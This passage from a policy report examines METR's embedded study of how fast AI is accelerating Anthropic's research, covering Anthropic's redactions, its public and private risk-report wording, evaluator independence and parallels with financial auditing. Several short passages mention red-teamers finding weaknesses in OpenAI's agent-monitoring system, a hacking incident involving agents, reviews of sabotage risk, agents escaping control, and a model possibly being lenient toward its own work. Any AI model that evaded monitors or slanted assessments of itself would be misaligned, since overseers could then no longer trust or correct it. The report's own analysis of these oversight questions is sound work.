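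gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the break itself. OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, a ratio of 7 would say almost nothing about AI's help. Perplexity also misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error. 机器之心 relays Kaplan's example that GPT-4o and o1 had nearly identical values, while their scores on Anthropic's index were 127 and 142.5.

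Kaplan also considers an index harder to manipulate than perplexity. If a regulator capped perplexity, a developer could make its figure look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers don't pay for low perplexity. To lower its index score, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

### Unreleased models and tests without room

A developer can also keep its best model off the market. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's best unreleased model scored 175.8 in August 2026 and 186.3 in November, a gain of 10.5 points. Over the same months, its released Fable models gained 4.8 points, rising from 174.6 to 179.4. Outsiders would have measured less than half of the improvement. If Anthropic later released the November model, outsiders would see a jump and might mistake the release date for the date of the speed-up. The delay matters most during a slowdown, when a company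 has good reason to hold models back while using them in its own research.

Released models are also becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. Under the formula above, a model whose ability is three units above the difficulty of a benchmark's questions gets 95% of them right, and a model four units above gets 98%. On a hundred questions, the two models differ by only three answers, and a few faulty questions could hide that difference. Near the middle of the scale, models one unit apart differ by about 23 answers.

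METR's older set of tasks had this problem by early 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had guessed how long people would take instead of timing them.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for its November report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. On METR's original chart, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models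 remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. The tasks that matter most for research often have no answer a computer can check. In one METR task, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Scoring such work takes expert time and involves judgment, so it is much harder to chart a trend from the results.

Results on tidy tasks can also exaggerate how well models perform in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons at an 80% success rate, extrapolated from index scores, with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own internal work. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap in level doesn't necessarily mean the trend is wrong, but Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October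 than the extrapolation predicted.

### An estimate for Anthropic

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in November that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. They started from METR's autumn study. METR estimated the total acceleration at a factor of about 2, said anything from 1.3 to 3 would be unsurprising, and attributed "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration to AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74. The same calculation for 1.3 and 3 gives a range from 1.2 to 2.4.

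By Redwood Research's formula, a 1.7-fold acceleration would require an uplift of about 3.7, close to the fourfold figure from Anthropic's March poll. The match is weak support for either number because staff had better models by October, and the exponents that Redwood Research considers plausible give uplifts from 2.8 to 11.

The estimate surprised the group. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November. It mostly responded by revising its forecasts rather than doubting METR's figures. When it kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7 estimate, the median date for AI that could replace a company's entire research staff was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May pushed the date later, because it implied slower growth since May.

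Anyone can redo these calculations, but the two inputs that matter most, the doubling and the 80%, came from evaluators with access to Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic redacted parts of METR's study, so other outsiders cannot check either one.

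## Evaluators working inside the companies

The doubling and the 80% behind that forecast come from a study METR did at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, and published on November 5. Forecasters have since used its estimates to predict when AI will run research alone. The estimates have also come up in debates over whether Anthropic has crossed a line in its own safety policy and how far the public should rely on an evaluator's word.

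An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access close to an employee's. They can ask for records the company never thought to publish, question the researchers who made them, and compare the company's private writing with its public statements. METR's study came close to this, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR only two weeks before the study ended.

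### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to go public, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took about two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours. That is a little more than Bodkin and colleagues budgeted for the auditors in their pilot of 22 comprehension audits. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI.

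Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training runs, and time with researchers who could explain the numbers. Anthropic could decline any request, yet METR got more than it had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them. Running even one familiar benchmark on one of those models would have tested the scores, much as Epoch AI tested developers' published scores on released models.

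One of the most useful things METR learned was when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. Suppose a model scores 10 points higher than an earlier one and staff got it six months later, which is a rate of 20 points a year. If Anthropic held the earlier model back for three months and released the later one immediately, the public release dates would be only three months apart, and an outsider would calculate 40 points a year. Staff dates remove this distortion, and a timeline based on them can also include models that Anthropic never sold.

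### Whether the models improved faster

Most of the METR team concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR gave a wide range for this speedup, from 1.3 to 3 times, and according to Brinsa the team was not unanimous about the doubling. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Choosing which experiment to run next is not such a task, so the estimate could be right even if the models' research judgment improved much more slowly.

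The benchmark evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's version of the capability index. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR changed its assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

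An invented example shows how that assumption can change the ratio so much. A model goes from answering 50% of a benchmark's questions correctly to answering 90%. If all the questions are equally hard, the formula in the previous section makes this a gain of 2.2 units of ability. If their difficulty varies widely, with a standard deviation of 2 units, the gain is about 3.5 units, because the questions the model has yet to solve are much harder than the rest. Suppose models made this improvement on one benchmark in 2025 and equally quickly on a newer one in 2026. An analyst who assumes that both benchmarks have the same spread of difficulty finds no acceleration, while one who assumes that only the newer benchmark has a wide spread finds a ratio of 1.6.

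The ratio also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores are the better guide to real ability. METR did not determine which explanation is right, and they have opposite implications for the estimate.

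Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which inflates any ratio that uses that period as its baseline. If the earlier rate had been 20% higher, the ratio of 1.9 would drop to about 1.6. However, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more plausible than a single jump. Nobody could have learned this from the publicly available models, so it is a good example of what access adds.

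METR's overall judgment of "about twice" drew on both the index and internal evidence that the public has not seen, so a reader who prefers 1.4 to 1.9 cannot tell how much the rest of the evidence should change that view.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR's figure of about 80% for AI's share of the acceleration is a subjective estimate. METR reached it by weighing explanations against each other and called it substantially uncertain. It confidently ruled out one explanation, faster growth in training compute. It thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

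On this account, if scores have grown at about 1.9 times the old rate ever since October 2025, whatever first sped them up must have faded while AI's help grew by a similar amount. Late adoption of reasoning training, which nostalgebraist suggested as the explanation for the break in Anthropic's trend, could explain the early boost, which would then have worn off. The rate may instead have kept rising through the year, with the index too noisy to show it. The published ratio fits both explanations, but they imply quite different things about 2027.

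The interviews help explain how AI could speed up research, but not by how much. In an interview that Brinsa relays, a researcher said that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, so people skipped some experiments, but that with AI they now tested many more. Another named hiring as probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Under the formula Redwood Research used, a company that doubled its research staff, beyond its earlier rate of hiring, would progress about 1.3 times as fast even if AI contributed nothing. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR had the headcount data to test the hiring explanation, but outsiders do not.

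Staff also voted in informal Slack polls using emoji reactions. Brinsa reports that the average answer in October was that Anthropic's strongest internal model sped up their own work roughly twelvefold. METR gave the polls very little weight. Voters could see earlier reactions, which may have influenced them, and enthusiasts were probably the most likely to vote. The March poll, which had a fourfold median, asked instead about output on projects that people would have been doing anyway, so the two results do not show that uplift tripled in seven months.

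The polls are still roughly compatible with METR's main estimate, if one allows for how people answer such questions. Taken literally, a twelvefold uplift would make progress nearly three times as fast by Redwood Research's formula. But in METR's survey of technical workers, people who said AI made them 3 times faster put the gain in value at only 1.4 to 2 times. Reducing the 12 in the same proportion gives an uplift of 5.6 to 8, which would make progress about 2 to 2.4 times as fast. The inputs are rough enough that the agreement may be luck.

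The share that METR assigned to AI has drawn a more specific objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a fuller version of Redwood Research's formula, in which progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Research compute here means the chips that run experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test, so the company has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more chips. Tadepalli concludes that AI then accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

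The 44% is easy to reconstruct. If labour and research compute both double, software progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. The required uplift also depends heavily on research compute. Doubling the overall pace takes an uplift of about 5.3 if research compute stays constant, but 2.5 if it grows in step with uplift. Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output is also 2.5.

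Tadepalli's objection rests on what Anthropic has reason to do, and only the company's records would show whether it actually gave researchers that many more chips. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rebut the objection, because the chips for experiments are a separate quantity. The objection also depends partly on what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers faster, one could fairly say that AI caused the whole gain, some of it indirectly.

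If experiments need chips in proportion to researchers' speed, a regulator could slow AI-driven progress by limiting research compute, as Tadepalli concludes. Such a limit would do much less if researchers using agents can progress quickly on the chips they already have.

Lorica also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research accelerating further over the next year. This is a forecast, so access to today's data can only partly support it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the study as showing that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. Such an extrapolation starts from the 2 and the 80%, and using the low end of either figure's plausible range would put the date much later.

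### What Anthropic kept back

The study's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions but not most of its best evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

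Redactions had mattered much less in METR's pilot with four companies early in 2026, probably because of its subject, which was whether agents might slip out of a company's control. Evidence about that shows where a company's defences are weak, but it doesn't show competitors how to speed up their research, as evidence about why research is going faster does.

After METR published, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on X. In the post, which the Associated Press reported and Brinsa relays, he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to pin down. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reason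 without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal".

Redactions require readers to trust METR more when a claim depends on interpretation than when it depends on a count. If METR had counted something, such as the share of 1,000 transcripts in which Claude led, readers would need to trust only that it counted honestly. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers have to accept METR's choice among those interpretations without seeing the alternatives.

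Six weeks before the study appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that this is a poor basis for policy. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that outside scientists will have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should be able to read the evidence and reach their own conclusions on hard scientific questions instead of relying on the evaluators' judgment. Cotra considers METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, fairly close to this standard. METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

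Cotra goes further and argues that talk of verification is premature, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general to confirm or refute and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Cotra says the greatest need is for far more concrete evidence, from both the companies and outside investigators who form and test hypotheses as scientists do.

Cotra's argument is stronger for safety claims than for figures on research automation. The claim "Claude led 26% of the work in August" is specific enough to be disproved, and the earlier sections describe how someone could do that. "Significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of 2" is closer to the kind of claim Cotra has in mind, because its meaning depends on a baseline and a measure that Anthropic did not publicly specify.

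Cotra favors openness partly because competitors find it socially and legally difficult to share details in private, so they learn about each other's safety practices mainly from what is public. Everybody gains if OpenAI copies a better way of monitoring agents from an Anthropic report, but if it copies the way Anthropic speeds up its experiments, the race gets faster, which people calling for a slowdown want to avoid. Anthropic's reason for redacting is therefore not just an excuse, though it also suits Anthropic commercially.

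The need to protect trade secrets cannot justify hiding everything permanently. In December, a month after METR's study, Anthropic published index scores for unreleased models. Secrets about research methods lose their value as competitors catch up, so an agreement could require the company to release redacted passages after, say, six months unless it gives a new reason to withhold each one. Readers could then eventually judge whether METR had interpreted the evidence sensibly. Another option is to show the unredacted file to a second team of evaluators and publish both teams' estimates of AI's share. If one team estimated 80% and the other 40%, the public would learn how uncertain the figure is without seeing any secrets.

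### The August risk report in public and in private

On the same day as the study, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR read both the public version and a private one, so it could compare the two, which nobody outside could have done.

The public version had said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that the acceleration behind one leading indicator was 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

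Anthropic's public wording was not false, and its private view that the estimate probably erred on the high side gave it some reason to put the figure below two. But readers could not tell whether "not yet by a factor of 2" meant 1.2 or 1.97. Those correspond to uplifts of about 1.5 and 5 under Redwood Research's formula, so the wording covered almost the whole range in dispute.

The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it in its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version in force since July 2026. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and when AI's automation of research, as opposed to growth in compute or other inputs, is a plausible cause.

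In a filing before its share sale, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's study or see the unredacted text, concludes from the study and the policy that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR, which reviewed the models of July 15, said only that it was plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The policy's wording supports Cotra's reading in one respect. The second condition requires only that AI be a plausible cause. METR's study, with its best guess of 80%, easily meets that condition, and even Tadepalli's figure of less than half might.

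The first condition is harder to judge. METR's baseline runs to October 2025, when AI was already giving some help, so progress might look faster against an earlier, purely human rate. But it might look slower against the fastest sustained rate, which the policy uses instead of the average, because METR's baseline includes Anthropic's slow stretch before late 2025. An estimate that could be 1.3 or 3 can't show whether a company has passed 2. A policy with such a threshold needs a rule for doubtful cases, such as treating it as crossed once an outside evaluator finds that plausible.

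METR's review also came late. It appeared on November 5, twelve weeks after Benzinga reported on the public version on August 14, and the vaguer statement went uncorrected in the meantime. Anthropic's automation index rose by about four points a month earlier in the year, and at that rate it would rise about a dozen points in twelve weeks. Letting the evaluator compare the public and private texts before publication would take a few days and catch this kind of difference while it still mattered.

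Anthropic did volunteer the document, however. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz counts 186 pages, almost all with new material, some of it alarming. Mowshowitz took this openness as a good sign, presuming that Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. METR's comparison of the two versions tested that presumption for one section. METR found softer wording in the public version, but its published conclusions do not mention anything catastrophic that was left out.

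### Changing terms of access

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic could have nearly complete control over METR's reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing. After its comments, METR made minor changes to wording and method but did not change its conclusions.

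An unused veto still affects what the public can infer, because the public cannot tell whether it was used. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews and blocks the three harshest. The public sees seven fairly friendly reviews and has no sign that the others exist. If the company can only redact text and must disclose its redactions, readers at least know that something is missing. Moving from a veto to this kind of redaction right therefore matters, even if the evaluator loses more text, as METR did in November.

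On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It linked this access to a commitment it had made in September and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose signatories promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that the team has six members and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis.

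| Work | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section (October 20) | The internal version of the risk report | Veto, and redaction of any part |
| Study of research speed and review of the research section (November 5) | Internal data, interviews and the private risk report | Redaction of non-public information, which METR could disclose |
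| Employee-like access (announced October 15) | Internal tools and systems, nearly as Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto over risk analysis |

The table is ordered from least to most access, not by date. Jurkovic and colleagues published five days after the announcement, but they started their work under the old terms and expect different terms in future.

The new access could remove the main weakness of the autumn study, in which METR analysed data that Anthropic had provided. Evaluators who can open the systems directly can choose the sample, notice channels or projects missing from the extracts, and check the extracts against their source. For the automation index, they would draw transcripts from the logs themselves instead of receiving a set.

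Giving evaluators access won't by itself make the results public. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, and it names compute and training information as commercially sensitive. The records needed to test Tadepalli's objection are of this kind. When Anthropic published its measurements in September, its stated aim was to narrow the gap between what the laboratories know and what the public knows. It now says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands. Six people working inside Anthropic can achieve this newer aim without the public learning any more than it did before.

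Evaluators have had close access at OpenAI too, though for a different purpose. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. One METR staff member had done a similar three-week exercise at Anthropic in March. An evaluator can show that a weakness is real by exploiting it. There is no equivalent test for estimating how much of a company's progress AI caused, so those estimates depend more on the evaluator's judgment and on months of access.

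### Whether the evaluators are independent

Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial test better than most auditors in other industries would. Chan and Huamani report that it is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations. In August METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could stay open if it lost one company's goodwill.

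METR does accept model access and tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. Its website says that companies it has worked with provide both, and that it uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Bot Mutiny reports that the free tokens Anthropic supplied for the autumn study were used mostly for data analysis. How METR uses the tokens creates more risk than their value does. If Claude helped to analyse the evidence on how much Claude speeds up research, any leniency toward its own work could affect an outside evaluator's report. METR could test for this by repeating part of the analysis with another developer's model, using tokens it paid for itself.

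METR can't do this work without the companies' permission, which they can withdraw. An evaluator who expects to ask for access again next year has a reason to phrase criticism gently. Each company also chooses its evaluators. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consulting firm Accenture, and it is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. A company with many evaluators could give the most access to the least troublesome. But it would be harder to influence several evaluators working on the same question than one.

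Cotra again proposes openness as the answer to this problem. If evaluators have to publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can see which of them were thorough, and a company gains little by hiring a friendly one. The redactions in the autumn study weaken that defence because they remove much of what METR based its judgment on, and a careless evaluator with the same access could have written the same conclusions.

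METR's record gives some reason to trust it anyway. It publicly objected to the answer options in Anthropic's staff survey, caught a missing response that Anthropic had counted as a negative one, and published the 1.97 figure. It also said that most of its best evidence was gone. An organisation protecting a client would be unlikely to do these things. But they show how METR treats the evidence it gets, and are little guide to what a company might withhold. After its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review.

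An evaluator could publish a list of every document, dataset and interview it requested, whether the company agreed, and how long it took. The list could describe sensitive items in general terms, as METR's table of redacted evidence did. If it showed, for example, that Anthropic had granted 58 of 60 requests and refused the two about research compute, readers would know which conclusions to doubt. Without the list, readers know only that Anthropic could decline requests, and have to guess which conclusions that affected.

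Employee-like access also makes evaluators' mistakes more serious. Company hardware protects Anthropic's secrets, but the company can see which files the evaluators open and so which questions they are pursuing. Using their own machines would avoid this but make leaks more likely. In August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that knows how several competing laboratories train their models is a far more attractive target than one that tests products already on sale, and a serious theft would give every company a good argument for withdrawing access.

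## What financial auditing shows about self-reported numbers

Financial auditors have long worked under the conditions METR faced at Anthropic. The company under audit holds the records, wants a good result and usually chooses the auditor, and the public never sees most of the evidence. Investors still rely on audited accounts because accounting has common definitions, executives face legal penalties for signing false accounts, and a public body inspects the auditors. Figures on research automation have few of these safeguards so far, and the safeguards have weaknesses even in finance.

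### How an audit works

Suppose a company reports sales of $100 million for the year ending December 31. Its managers are making several claims, which auditors call assertions: the sales happened, none are missing, and each has the right value and falls in the right year. Goods that left the warehouse on January 2, for example, belong in the next year's accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the auditing standards for companies listed in the US. Its standard on evidence, *AS 1105*, lists five kinds of assertion. The table applies them to Anthropic's statement that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August.

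| Assertion | For sales | For the 26% |
|---|---|---|
| Existence or occurrence | Each recorded sale happened | Claude really led the tasks rated as AI-led |
| Completeness | No sale is missing | No research work is missing from the task list |
| Valuation or allocation | Right amount, right year | Right rating and weight, right month |
| Rights and obligations | The company owned what it sold | The work was Anthropic's and not a contractor's |
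| Presentation and disclosure | Clear labels and notes | The definition, the grader and any exclusions appear beside the figure |

The auditor first looks at the company's controls, which are routines for preventing errors, such as software that won't issue an invoice until the warehouse records a shipment. If the controls work, the auditor can test fewer individual sales. The auditor checks for invented sales by picking entries from the sales ledger and looking for the shipping record behind each one, and for missing sales by starting from the shipping records and looking for the ledger entries. The auditor also writes directly to customers to confirm what they owe.

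Auditors try to find only errors large enough to matter, which they call material. The PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 11* (2010) takes its test from the US Supreme Court: a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have seen it as significantly changing the overall picture. The auditor has to turn this into an amount of money. A common rule of thumb is 5% of pre-tax profit, or $10 million for a company with a profit of $200 million. The auditor then sets a lower limit for each account, perhaps $6 million, because several errors below the threshold could together exceed it.

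At the end of an audit, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are fair in all material respects. The opinion rests on "reasonable assurance", which is a high degree of confidence but not a guarantee. In *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets and oversees the PCAOB, describes reasonable assurance as the goal of an audit.

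### Which steps work for automation figures

Most of the methods financial auditors use to gather evidence also work for figures on research automation. Auditors can regrade a sample of logged tasks to look for false entries, and compare the logs with cloud bills to look for missing ones. A useful control would require someone whose team the index doesn't measure to approve any change to the task list, the weights or the grader's instructions.

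An auditor who followed the PCAOB's standard on evidence would have to reject some of the published figures. Anthropic's fourfold uplift came from a poll of staff, and under that standard, answers from a company's staff are never enough on their own. Polling 1,300 people instead of 130 wouldn't help, because more evidence of the same kind can't make up for poor quality.

The standard also covers numbers that depend on an expert's judgment, such as the value of an unusual investment. The auditor has to examine the expert's data, assumptions and methods, and needs more evidence the more power the company has over the expert. Anthropic trained the model that grades its research, so it has about as much power over the grader as a company could have over an expert.

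The hard part for the auditor is deciding whether the figure is right. If a company sells a one-year software subscription on December 1, accounting rules put one month of the price in this year's revenue and eleven months in next year's, and competent accountants will agree on that split. No such rule settles whether Claude "led" an experiment that a researcher had sketched on a whiteboard, or how much weight a day of planning should get. The invented team in an earlier section had an AI-led share of 14%, 25% or 40%, depending on the weights, and an auditor could confirm all three figures.

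Until a common standard exists, an auditor can report whether a company followed its own written method. This is useful, particularly if the company must announce any change of method and recalculate earlier figures. But such an audit won't let a regulator compare Anthropic's 26% with a figure from OpenAI.

Accounts also contain a cross-check that automation figures lack. In double-entry bookkeeping, a sale appears both as revenue and as cash or money owed, and the customer has a matching record. A company that invents a sale also has to invent a payment or a debt. When Claude leads a task at Anthropic, there is no separate payment for it, so the only outside trace is a tiny part of a cloud bill.

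To apply materiality, someone must decide how large an error regulators can accept. If a legal duty began at 30%, an error of four points would matter for a company that reported 26%, and an error of one point would matter for a company that reported 29%. By the usual sampling formula, a checker would need to grade about 460 tasks for a margin of error of four points and about 7,900 for a margin of one point. Checking therefore takes the most work when a company reports a figure just under the threshold, which is also when it has the strongest reason to understate the figure.

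### The reforms after Enron

Enron, a US energy trader, collapsed in 2001 after using partnerships to keep debts out of its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned about $25 million from the 2000 audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (*Public Law 107–204*, 2002), which put new duties on executives and auditors and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB).

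A listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer now have to sign a statement with each periodic report that it fairly presents the company's finances in all material respects. Under the U.S. Code's *Securities and commodities fraud* provisions, an executive who signs knowing that the report falls short faces up to $1 million in fines and 10 years in prison, or up to $5 million and 20 years if the violation is willful. A prosecutor still has to prove what the executive knew, so the threat is weaker against someone who avoided learning about problems. The Act therefore also makes executives responsible for the company's internal controls.

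Research on what the signatures achieved is mixed. In the summer of 2002, just before the Act passed, the SEC ordered the heads of the largest US companies to swear to their recent accounts. *Is CEO certification of earnings numbers value-relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors barely reacted. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) studied the 42 bank holding companies under the same order. Their share prices rose on certification, and Hirtle linked the gains to how opaque the banks were. AI research is also opaque, so Hirtle's result is the more encouraging one for automation figures. However, share prices reflect what investors believed, not whether the accounts became more accurate.

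*Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that after 2002, companies did less to flatter their profits through accounting choices, such as optimistic estimates of unpaid bills, and more through real decisions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. This shift can't be credited to the signatures alone, because the rest of the Act arrived at the same time, amid public anger over Enron. Still, a similar shift could happen with automation figures. An AI company whose chief executive signs the figure might stop misreporting how much work AI leads and start adding human approvals that keep the true figure low.

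Auditors have to report on a company's controls as well as its accounts, keep their working papers for at least seven years, and have a second partner review each audit. A similar record-keeping rule would cost AI companies little and be very useful. If Anthropic deleted the August transcripts and the grader's instructions, nobody could check the 26% figure later.

### Who inspects the auditors

The PCAOB inspects an audit firm every year if the firm audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise at least every three years. Its inspectors choose which audits to examine, some for their risk and some at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. In 2024 they examined parts of over 800 audits at 171 firms. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025), firms had signed their opinions without enough evidence to support them in 39% of these audits, down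 from 46% in 2023. These rates don't describe audits in general, because inspectors pick many difficult ones.

The 2025 results for the six largest firms, which Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* lists one by one, were much better:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
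| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| All six | 34% | 26% | 13% |

Accounts can be correct even if the audit was deficient. The industry body CAQ (2026) reports that the 312 audits behind the 2025 column led to only one restatement (a correction of published accounts). That is reassuring, although companies restate accounts only if someone finds the error.

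CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) questions whether the firms improved as much as their results suggest. Their combined deficiency rate fell from 20% to 8%, below the 14% to 17% that the trend in earlier years pointed to. The post puts the odds of so large a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. It considers it more plausible that the board, or the SEC, which oversees it, removed findings that inspectors had proposed, though it acknowledges that this is speculation. It also notes that the four reports came out months later than the year before, on dates spread over nine weeks. Ernst & Young attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

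Outsiders can't settle the question because the law keeps inspection drafts and correspondence confidential, so the deficiency rate has also become a self-reported number. Publishing how many findings the inspectors proposed and how many were kept would resolve much of the doubt without naming any client.

An attempt in Congress to abolish the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) failed in 2025. The SEC then removed four of the board's five members and named a new chair (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025) reports a 2026 budget of $362.1 million and a smaller workforce. In August 2026 the board was planning to close the office that represents investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it created five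 enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). It also plans to judge each firm's system of quality control instead of counting deficient audits, which would deprive outsiders of the measure that showed the 2025 drop.

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" for AI, a non-profit body that, like the PCAOB, could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The PCAOB's experience suggests protecting the new body's budget and membership from sudden changes. Otherwise AI companies could weaken it by winning over only the officials who appoint its members.

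### Figures outside the accounts

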